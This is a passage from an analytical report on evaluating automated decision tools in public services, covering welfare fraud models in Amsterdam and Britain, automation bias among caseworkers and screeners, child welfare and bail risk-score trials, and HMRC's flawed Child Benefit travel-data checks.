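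In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the council agreed the following April. The city returned to using caseworkers. Its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch people, the same groups the model seemed to disadvantage in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision". Stopping a model whose fairness was in doubt was reasonable, but the pilot can't show whether applicants are better off without it.

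### Britain's model for benefit advances

Amsterdam had data on its applicants but too few cases. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had the opposite problem with a model, already in use at scale, that scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is an early payment to a new claimant, and the department made 1.4 million of them in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Staff review the requests the model marks as high risk and decide whether to pay.

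DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, covers requests from the year to April 2025. The department compared how likely the model was to refer each group's requests to staff, and how likely those referrals were to be correct. In the table, 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
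|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Claimants reporting an illness | Other claimants | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department treats a result as good when both numbers are above 1 or both are below it, since the model then refers a group more often where it finds more fraud. By that standard the model failed for claimants over 45, whom it referred more often although the referrals were less often correct. It also failed for non-UK nationals. (Claimants aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, and the department advised caution.)

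These two measures correspond to the share flagged and the share of flags that are wrong. The department did not report the measure that Amsterdam chose, but its ratios put a lower limit on it. Let *r* be the ratio in the referral column, *c* the ratio in the last column and *t* the share of the comparison group's referrals that are correct. The ratio of wrongly referred people, as a share of each group, is then

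*r* × (1 − *c* × *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

When *c* is below 1, the result is greater than *r*. Non-UK nationals were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be wrongly referred, and claimants aged 55–65 at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35–44. The 0.97 for non-UK nationals was not significantly different from 1, but the ratio would still be 2.27 if *c* were exactly 1. These disparities are much larger than the 30% in Smart Check's first version, by the measure that worried Amsterdam. With so many cases, they are also very unlikely to be due to chance.

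The results for couples show how lenient the department's standard is. Referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as referrals of single people, but the model referred couples almost as often. The department counted this as a good outcome because both ratios of couples to single people were below 1. If more than about 21% of single people's referrals were correct, couples were more likely than single people to be wrongly referred. The assessment gives only the ratios, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the case.

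### The case for keeping the model and the case against

DWP concluded that there was "minimal concern" of discrimination or harm to honest claimants, and kept using the model while preparing to retrain it. A person makes every decision, and staff don't know whether a request came from the model or from a random control group. The model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. Honest claimants whom it referred typically waited one day longer for their money. The department also argued that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so honest requests from some groups can resemble fraudulent ones even if those groups are no more dishonest.

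The ratios also make referrals seem more common than they are. The model referred claimants aged 35–44 at one forty-ninth of the rate for those over 66, so even if it referred everyone over 66, it referred at most 2% of the younger group. For claimants aged 55–65, the limit is just under 6%. If referring an honest claimant delays the claim by a day, and removing the model would mean checking many more people, leaving it in place for a few months seems defensible.

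The one-day figure is a median for referred requests that staff approved. Up to half of those claimants may have waited longer, some of them much longer. The figure also leaves out honest people whom staff refused. The department counts every refusal as a correct referral, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant improves the model's record. A claimant can apply again after a refusal, but that does little to help them buy food that week.

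The argument about fraudsters explains how a disparity might arise, but the disparity harms honest claimants whatever its cause. Retraining may not remove it. When DWP decided to keep the current model in use, it had not shown that a retrained model would be fairer, though it did promise further analysis after the retraining. Amsterdam's experience suggests that a correction needs testing on new cases.

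### Testing for discrimination without the data

The department considered age the only protected characteristic it could analyse. It asks claimants about ethnicity, disability and other characteristics, but answering is optional. It analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of the claimants concerned have answered, and the response rate among those the model referred was lower. The assessment therefore can't show whether the model treats Black and white claimants, or men and women, differently. The department also couldn't examine combinations of characteristics, which was de Zwart's concern in Amsterdam.

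The department examined nationality but said it is not a protected characteristic. That is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Equality Act 2010, under which race includes nationality. If nationality counts, the department had evidence of a large disparity in a protected characteristic but did not report it as one.

The 70% rule guards against bias from missing answers. People who distrust the department may be less likely to answer, and the model may also treat them differently. A low response rate makes an estimate less certain, but the estimate can still be useful. Suppose half of the referred claimants answer the ethnicity question, and 20% of those are Black. If the share among the others is between 10% and 40%, the overall share is between 15% and 30%. With a 70% response rate, it would be between 17% and 26%. If 10% of all claimants are Black, the model refers them disproportionately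 even at the low end of the wider range.

Governments have good reasons to be wary of collecting more demographic data. Çapkurt recounts that, until 2020, the Dutch benefits agency used a risk model that could select people for investigation by nationality. The data protection authority found its processing of second nationality unlawful, Çapkurt adds. The model flagged mainly vulnerable people, and the affected families had to produce many documents to defend their claims. Welfare applicants may reasonably hesitate to state their ethnicity to an agency that could investigate them.

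Leaving a characteristic out of the model doesn't prevent bias, because other inputs can stand in for it. Smart Check didn't use nationality, yet its first version was biased by nationality. The city could discover this only because it held that sensitive data separately and compared it with the results.

An agency can keep the two uses apart by storing the answers where neither caseworkers nor the model can access them, and having a separate team of statisticians produce the totals. Outsiders can also test for disparities without seeing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how journalists did this in Amsterdam. European data protection law barred the city from sharing data on how the model had scored applicants, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned aggregate results. The journalists had to trust the city's figures,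 and the city failed to reproduce some of its own results exactly, but they still found a disparity affecting parents that the city's analysis had missed.

DWP also wouldn't have to ask everyone. It could survey 3,000 referred claimants and 3,000 others after their requests were settled, with an independent body asking the questions and following up with those who don't reply. If 20% of the referred claimants belonged to a particular ethnic group and everyone replied, the survey would estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points. Missing answers would widen the range, as above. DWP would need to hold sensitive data on only a few thousand people to test a model that scores more than a million requests.

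A survey covers only the groups that someone thinks to ask about, such as those defined by age or ethnicity. The people a system fails may share only an unusual travel route, like the Northern Ireland families wrongly flagged by Britain's Child Benefit checks. Evaluators can look for such groups by reading a sample of the wrong flags, noting what the cases share, and testing any pattern on new cases.

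## Staff who check the system's output

In most of the systems described so far, a member of staff sees the output before anything happens to the person concerned. How many errors reach the public therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong and how often staff notice. If *e* is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, and *c* is the share of those errors that staff catch, then

share of cases with an error passed on = *e* × (1 − *c*)

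Suppose a tool is wrong in 9% of cases and staff catch 80% of its errors. They pass on errors in 9% × 20%, or 1.8%, of cases. If their workload grows after the rollout and they catch only 40%, they pass on errors in 5.4% of cases. In 10,000 cases, that is 540 errors instead of 180, with the same software. Even a better tool might not make up for the weaker check. If a new version were wrong in only 6% of cases and staff still caught 40% of its errors, they would pass on errors in 3.6% of cases, twice the original rate. An evaluator who tests only the software can't detect this, so the evaluation needs to cover the staff and the system together.

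Staff may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of omission, where staff overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where they act on a wrong flag despite evidence against it. Staff can also ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

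### Caseworkers who saw wrong answers

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong chatbot advice affects people who help clients apply for SNAP, the American food assistance program. In mid-2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work unaided and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They scripted the suggestions to control how many were wrong, from none to 21.

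The unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with suggestions answered 70% correctly. But wrong suggestions lowered accuracy considerably. The table covers the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the accuracy at which the chatbot's good and bad advice would cancel out.

| Question | Correct with no suggestion | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
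|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Almost any chatbot helps with hard questions, because caseworkers rarely know the answer, but on easy questions it has to be right about 81% of the time to avoid doing harm. That figure is rough, because only four of the 35 questions were easy. A pilot that uses mostly hard questions will therefore overstate a chatbot's usefulness in a job that consists mainly of routine ones. The real chatbot that inspired the experiment was 85% accurate on the multiple-choice questions, but only 76% on a subset that the researchers reworded as open questions, which are closer to what clients ask.

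The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between accurate and inaccurate chatbots. Caseworkers also rejected good advice, and those whose chatbot was right every time still got 35% of the hard questions wrong.

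The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and no client depended on the answers. In real work, caseworkers who doubt a suggestion can consult the rulebook, so the experiment may understate how many errors they would catch. But participants had no other tasks to do at the same time, which may have made errors easier to catch.

### Call screeners who corrected wrong scores

Experienced staff did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which calls to a child welfare hotline to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records. A technical fault then caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so some of the scores the screeners saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

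When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. They evidently used information besides the score. They had heard the call and could open the underlying records, which were correct even when the score was not. They had also learned the job without a score, and the researchers wondered whether new recruits would do as well.

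Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. If the score for risk of removal from home was 18 or more, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They investigated 66% of the calls that showed such a score, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. Some of those mistaken scores may have belonged to calls that warranted investigation because of what the caller said, since the corrected score is only an estimate of risk. Still, screeners would have been a fairly weak check against unnecessary investigations.

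The screeners also seem to have compensated for individual wrong scores without identifying the fault that caused them. The display didn't include the inputs, and the researchers thought showing them might have exposed the fault or discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

### Trials that measured harm to children

A tool can improve decisions even if staff miss some of its errors. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether a similar child protection score improved decisions in a Colorado county. For 17 months from November 2020, they randomly chose which families' scores a team of about five social workers could see when discussing whether to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group, so teams still could not see scores for the comparison group.

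The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the developers controlled. An index of six kinds of visit associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower where the score was available (*p* = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The share of children with extremely high harm, defined as the top 1% of the whole sample, was 0.6% with the score and 1.5% without it. That result is statistically stronger, but the researchers had not specified it in advance.

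Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy, without investigating more families overall or more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills concluded from the discussion notes that condensing the family's history into a number may have let the teams concentrate on what had changed. An evaluator who checked only whether staff followed the score would have concluded that it made no difference.

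The trial had only 30% power to detect an effect on visits in which a doctor recorded maltreatment. Gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others appeared to narrow, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier drafts had reported a highly significant result, which the researchers traced to a software error. The trial produced much better data on harm than any of the pilots described so far, but the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

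*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer reports are weaker evidence of improved safety than fewer injuries would be, partly because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. The Colorado trial, by contrast, detected no significant effect on removals or later reports. A county that wants to adopt such a score can't assume that its staff will use it in either of these ways.

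### A judge who mostly kept to the same decisions

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a score that predicts whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. Court staff gave the judge the score and a recommendation only in even-numbered cases. The first 1,891 cases showed little overall effect. The judge released 74.4% of people without cash bail when given the score and 74.8% when not.

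*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and in 24% when the judge had. Seeing the score changed some decisions but didn't make them significantly more accurate. Following every recommendation would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it.

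The researchers faced the selective labels problem, since nobody knows how a person held on bail would have behaved if released without it. Random assignment solves part of this problem because both groups should contain the same share of people who would have appeared in court without bail. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on more of them. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups, but not the error rate in each.

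The published counts allow a rough version of this calculation for missed court dates:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Released without bail, missed court | 218 (23.1%) | 221 (23.3%) |
| Released without bail, attended court | 487 (51.6%) | 484 (51.1%) |

Wrong decisions were about 0.8 percentage points more common with the score, with wrong releases up 0.2 points and unnecessary bail up 0.6. The 95% interval for that change runs from a 6.6-point decrease to an 8.1-point increase, so the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit or harm, even though it was randomised and had nearly 2,000 cases. It also involved only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out, and another judge might defer to the score more or ignore it. *Triage Score* (2026) makes the same three-way comparison using a new randomised trial of the same instrument in Utah.

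### Whether a human check justifies using a tool

Governments often defend an automated system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, as the Home Office minister did with the asylum tools. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight from around the world. He concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt flawed tools, and let agencies and suppliers blame front-line workers for failing to correct the tools' errors.

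The Los Angeles experiment supports Green's first point, and the Allegheny study partly contradicts it. The Colorado trial doesn't settle the question, because it measured whether decisions improved with a score, not whether workers noticed when the score was wrong. But it shows that staff with a fallible tool can do better than staff alone. The workers in that trial had information the tool lacked, knew what the score was based on, and discussed each case as a group. Green's conclusion is too pessimistic for conditions like these, but it is much more convincing where a single caseworker under time pressure can check the output only against a long document the tool was meant to save them from reading.

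His remedy doesn't depend on how pessimistic one is. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to publish evidence that the proposed human check works and that the algorithm improves decisions, and then get public approval. A pilot could supply that evidence, but only if it tests the check under the conditions staff will face later.

### How a pilot can flatter the check

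The staff in a pilot are rarely typical. Volunteers, who received most of the licences in the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot trial, may be more curious about a tool's faults than colleagues who have it imposed on them. Experienced staff are more likely to recognise a wrong answer than newer staff. Suppose a tool has a 9% error rate and the pilot's staff catch 80% of its errors, so that 1.8% of its outputs are errors nobody catches. If three-quarters of users after rollout are newer staff who catch only 40%, and the rest still catch 80%, that figure rises to 4.5%. The share of newer staff can grow quickly when an agency expands, as with the temporary staff in the rollout of Britain's Child Benefit checks.

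Working conditions also change after a pilot. Pilot staff often have lighter caseloads, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on automated advice. They also cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to account for their decisions. Caseworkers who know that evaluators will read their files have to account for their decisions during the pilot, but perhaps not afterwards.

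Novelty is harder to separate from other causes. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the Los Angeles chatbot also had a 14-week live pilot, in which use tended to decline. Staff who still use a tool after the novelty wears off may have learned its weaknesses or stopped looking for them. In Colorado, the benefit was similar for children referred in each of the first three quarters of the sample and absent for those referred in the last. Grimon and Mills plausibly suggest that there was too little time left to observe hospital visits for the last group, but fading attention would produce the same pattern.

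Evaluators can also be misled if they ask staff whether the tool influenced them. The Home Office asked its asylum caseworkers, who said it had not. But people affected by automation bias don't know which errors they missed. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, so an evaluator would have learned almost nothing about the quality of the advice from their opinions.

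### Checking in everyday use

British social workers increasingly use AI to transcribe meetings and draft case notes. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 of them from 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who bought and evaluated the tools. Almost all the social workers described benefits, Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reported, but councils' evaluations focused on efficiency rather than the people receiving care. The institute also found hallucinations and bias that councils weren't fully assessing.

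*Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that social workers differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. Without agreement on who checks the notes, a council has little basis for assuming that staff catch any particular share of the errors. Yet the workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for mistakes in the notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. This is close to the shift of blame that Green describes. Interviews can't establish how often wrong notes get through. To measure that, councils would have to compare a sample of finished notes with recordings of the meetings.

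A social worker checking a note had at least been present for the conversation, but several senior people at West Midlands Police accepted a false statement about an event that never took place. In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised Aston Villa to admit no Maccabi Tel Aviv fans to a football match. The force then wrote a report explaining the risks for the group's meeting on 24 October. The report described a fictitious 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that an interviewee told the police inspectorate the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search.

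The invented match did not cause the original ban, which the group had agreed on 16 October. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter dated 10 October also contained questionable information, some of it from an AI search. The committee said the force "failed to do even basic due diligence", and it saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. The chief constable twice told MPs that AI was not the source, then corrected this in writing, and the committee accepted that he had not known his answers were wrong.

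This case shows that several layers of checking can add little protection, although it was not a pilot and no evaluation of an approved tool would have covered it. If three people each independently catch 60% of errors, only 6.4% get past all three. If the second and third assume that the first has checked, 40% get through. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that confirmation bias had influenced its assessment of the fans. People are less likely to check a claim that fits what they already believe, even when checking would take only a minute.

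### Measuring the check directly

The most direct test is to plant errors. Evaluators take closed cases, have specialists agree on the right answer, and put known mistakes into some of the tool's outputs. They then mix these cases with ordinary work and count how many mistakes staff correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unethical to show screeners wrong scores at random in live child welfare cases, so closed cases or simulations are better for high-stakes decisions. Evaluators should tell staff that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

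Evaluators need far fewer cases to measure how often staff catch errors if they plant the errors themselves. At a 9% error rate, they would need about 1,100 ordinary cases to obtain 100 errors, and would then have to find them. If staff catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. To compare normal and heavy workloads, a department would need only about 20 planted errors per group to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 40%, but about 290 per group to detect a drop from 80% to 70%. Evaluators should spread the errors across many members of staff, because 100 tests of five people mostly measure how well those five people catch errors.

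The mistakes should resemble real ones. They should include omissions, since staff can spot a wrong date more easily than a missing paragraph, and false statements that support what staff are likely to believe. Some staff should decide the same cases without the tool. In Los Angeles, caseworkers often didn't know the answer to begin with, and evaluators could distinguish ignorance from the effect of bad advice only because one group worked without the tool.

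Departments can also record how often staff override the tool, but the overall rate means little. Suppose two teams each handle 1,000 outputs, of which 90 are wrong, and each overrides 118:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 72 of 90 | 11 of 90 |
| Right outputs overridden | 46 of 910 | 107 of 910 |
| Overall override rate | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Wrong decisions, if staff correct every wrong output they override | 64 | 186 |

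Team A catches most of the errors. Team B overrides almost at random and makes twice as many wrong decisions as it would by accepting every output. Evaluators can distinguish the teams only by establishing which outputs were right, which requires either planting errors or having specialists review a random sample of both accepted and overridden outputs.

Time per case is an easier warning sign to measure. A caseworker who approves a summary of a 50-page transcript in three minutes has not checked it against the transcript. An average can hide such cases: the asylum caseworkers took about 49 minutes per transcript with a summary, which could mean that everyone took 49 minutes, or that two-thirds took 68 and the rest took 11. A department should therefore look at the whole distribution, and at whether the shortest times become more common as caseloads rise. But spending enough time on a case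 doesn't prove that a caseworker checked it carefully. In Los Angeles, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, and caseworkers still accepted most of the wrong suggestions.

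## Changes made between the pilot and the rollout

A pilot's result applies only to the combination of data, software, settings, staff and checks that the pilot tested. If a department changes any of these before the rollout, even an accurate result may not describe the system being rolled out.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, made several changes between piloting a check on Child Benefit claims and expanding it in 2025. The check matched data with travel records and did not use a risk score or a language model. It is unusually well documented because the UK's public spending watchdog investigated it.

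### The Child Benefit pilot of 2024

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually stop qualifying, but they may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and 16th birthday, so wrong payments can continue for years.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the pilot worked. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline records and returned 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. Experienced HMRC staff then looked for these people in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages, and dropped anyone who still appeared to have a job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the rest and wrote to them asking for proof of residence. People who didn't reply lost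 the benefit.

HMRC knew the travel records were imperfect. They include passengers who booked a flight and never boarded. The pilot also used only flight records, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

The PAYE check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC suspended the other 3,656 claims and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and that the full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent.

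### What changed in 2025

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment in every case. It had planned to use experienced compliance staff, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check takes some judgment because, for example, an occupational pension can look like a wage. HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, after payment had stopped.

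Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to this change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, later told a January hearing that the purpose was to streamline the process (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). HMRC told the auditors that staffing was the main reason.

At the same workshop, HMRC decided to change the letter. It had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify people who could keep the benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. It began sending everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC believes that most claimants in the rollout received the long version, which it had not tested.

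The Home Office data also covered five years of travel instead of one. HMRC had not planned this change, so a review of planned changes would not have caught it. HMRC discovered it only after the rollout began, because the share of records that matched was about the same as before. Data covering a longer period is more likely to contain an error about any given family. If one family in 100 makes a trip in a given year that appears to have no return, about five in 100 will have made one within five years. Some parents received enquiries about absences that had ended before their child was born.

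### Comparing the two on one base

The pilot's 61% excludes people already removed by the PAYE check. In the rollout, HMRC removed such people after suspending them, so its enquiries include them. To make the two stages comparable, the National Audit Office calculated both figures as a share of all the matches HMRC investigated.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
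| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Removed by PAYE check | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Suspended but accepted as eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 14,156 (59%) |

The share of matches wrongly suspended (last row) rose much more than the share of ineligible claims fell. In the pilot, 46% of the matches were eligible people, and the PAYE check missed 73% of them, so HMRC wrongly suspended 34% of the matches (46% × 73%). In the rollout, 59% were eligible and HMRC did no employment check first, so it wrongly suspended all 59%.

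These figures give a rough breakdown of the 14,156 wrongful suspensions. If HMRC had applied the pilot's process to 23,794 matches and obtained the same results, it would have wrongly suspended about 8,000 families. Dropping the upfront check adds about 3,000. The remaining 3,100 come from the higher share of matched people whom HMRC accepted as eligible. If that higher share is counted before the dropped check, it accounts for about 2,300 and the check for about 3,850. Removing the check did considerable harm, but more than half of the wrongful suspensions were predictable from the pilot's results.

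It is less clear why HMRC accepted more people as eligible. HMRC attributes the difference to its decision that autumn to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agreed that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, in which case some ineligible people kept the benefit. But the pilot may also have undercounted eligible people, since it counted those who never replied as ineligible, and some of them may have missed the letter. The longer travel period probably contributed too. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

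### Why the figures given to Parliament kept changing

HMRC told Parliament in January that 71% of the suspended families had turned out to be eligible. By March, the figure was about 60%. Marks (2026) gave corrected monthly figures in a September letter to the Treasury Committee, and these can be used to identify what went wrong.

| Date | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected |
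|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 | 9,600 |
| July 2026 | – | 14,400 | 9,300 |

The early counts of eligible families were too high because of a recording error. HMRC had included cases that it assessed but never opened, according to a summary of its March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

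The early counts of ineligible families were low for a different reason. An eligible parent who has just lost an income phones quickly, but HMRC concludes that someone has emigrated only after the deadlines for replying have passed. The share of closed cases found ineligible rose from about 8% at the end of December to 41% two months later. An evaluator who judged the rollout on its closed cases in late December would have concluded that the travel data were almost always wrong.

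The pilot's reported rate of non-compliance also fell, from nearly three-quarters of enquiries to 61%. HMRC was still giving the higher figure in November 2025, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). Claimants later overturned about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal, as The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported. If the 2,245 cases are those that remained after appeals, HMRC had originally found about 2,610, or 71% of its enquiries. Appeals therefore seem to account for most of the fall.

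### What the pilot had already shown

Families in Northern Ireland often fly from Belfast and return through Dublin, then cross a land border where nobody records them. In the pilot, the travel data flagged 129 Northern Ireland families, of whom only 28 had left, according to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*. In the rollout, HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and found 744 of them, or 90%, eligible.

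The pilot included enough Northern Ireland cases to reveal the problem, but nobody seems to have broken the results down by region before the rollout. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, suggested to the committee that there might have been too few cases, and put the number at about 140. If the data had been as reliable in Northern Ireland as in the whole pilot, about 70 of the 129 families would have left, and the chance of finding 28 or fewer would have been far below one in a billion. About 20 cases would usually have been enough to reveal a difference that large. Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds to give tax and benefit advice, said it could have warned HMRC if it had known about the checks.

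The pilot had also shown that 1,411 of the 3,656 families whose payments HMRC stopped were entitled to them. HMRC thought the result supported suspending payments first, because the remaining 61% was a higher success rate than its other checks achieved. Its equality assessment expected eligible claimants to face only a "small additional administrational burden". An internal report argued that stopping the money would also prompt people to get in touch, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC's performance measures covered suspected fraud, confirmed fraud and losses prevented. Even in the rollout, HMRC couldn't tell the auditors the average time eligible families had waited for their payments to resume.

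HMRC had another chance to find the problems during the rollout. For the first seven weeks, it opened only 200 to 400 enquiries a week, about 2,000 in all. It scaled up in mid-September but didn't start deciding cases until October. Calls from claimants rose from 8% of active enquiries to 13% in the last week of September. Around the middle of October, HMRC realised it needed to act, but it opened another 9,800 enquiries in the two weeks beginning 13 October.

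### HMRC's defence and the second rollout

HMRC has apologised and accepted that removing the check was a mistake. It also points out that the first rollout found more than 9,000 people claiming money they weren't entitled to and saved about £60 million, that it fixed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, and that it backdated payments to eligible families. It says staff made the decisions to suspend people manually, not a computer. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. HMRC cites this low total as a sign of limited harm, but claimants had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress.

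HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a different process. It gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends anything, checks employment first, and uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flights. It excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. The new forms have 15 to 18 questions, and many claimants don't have to answer all of them. HMRC initially opened no more than 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled. It raised the limit to 100 in late April.

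By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries. Weekly limits of 50 and 100 would have produced only about 1,350 by the end of June, so the pace must have later risen to several hundred a week. About 650 cases had closed, almost half of them ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with the 39% in the first rollout, but that figure includes the people whom the PAYE check later removed. Without them, the first rollout's rate was also about 49%. These early results suggest that the new selection rules have improved little beyond restoring the old check, although the cases that close first may not be typical.

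The change in timing matters more. About half of the people who receive a letter may still be eligible, but those who reply within the month keep their payments while HMRC checks their eligibility. Under the first rollout, eligible people who were selected by mistake lost their payments.

HMRC expects to save less than it had planned, and Marks says HMRC may extend the travel period again to make up some of the difference. This time it promises to exclude absences that predate the claim. It could test the new period on roughly 27,000 closed cases from the pilot and the first rollout before writing to anyone.

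### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme also matched records and removed a human check, but its pilot had tested the faulty method. The Department of Human Services compared what welfare recipients had declared with their tax records. Officers had previously done this by hand, reviewing about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

The new method took a person's income for a longer period, often a year, and averaged it over fortnights. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully declaring no income. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore counts $13,000 as earned while they were on benefits, and calculates a debt they don't owe.

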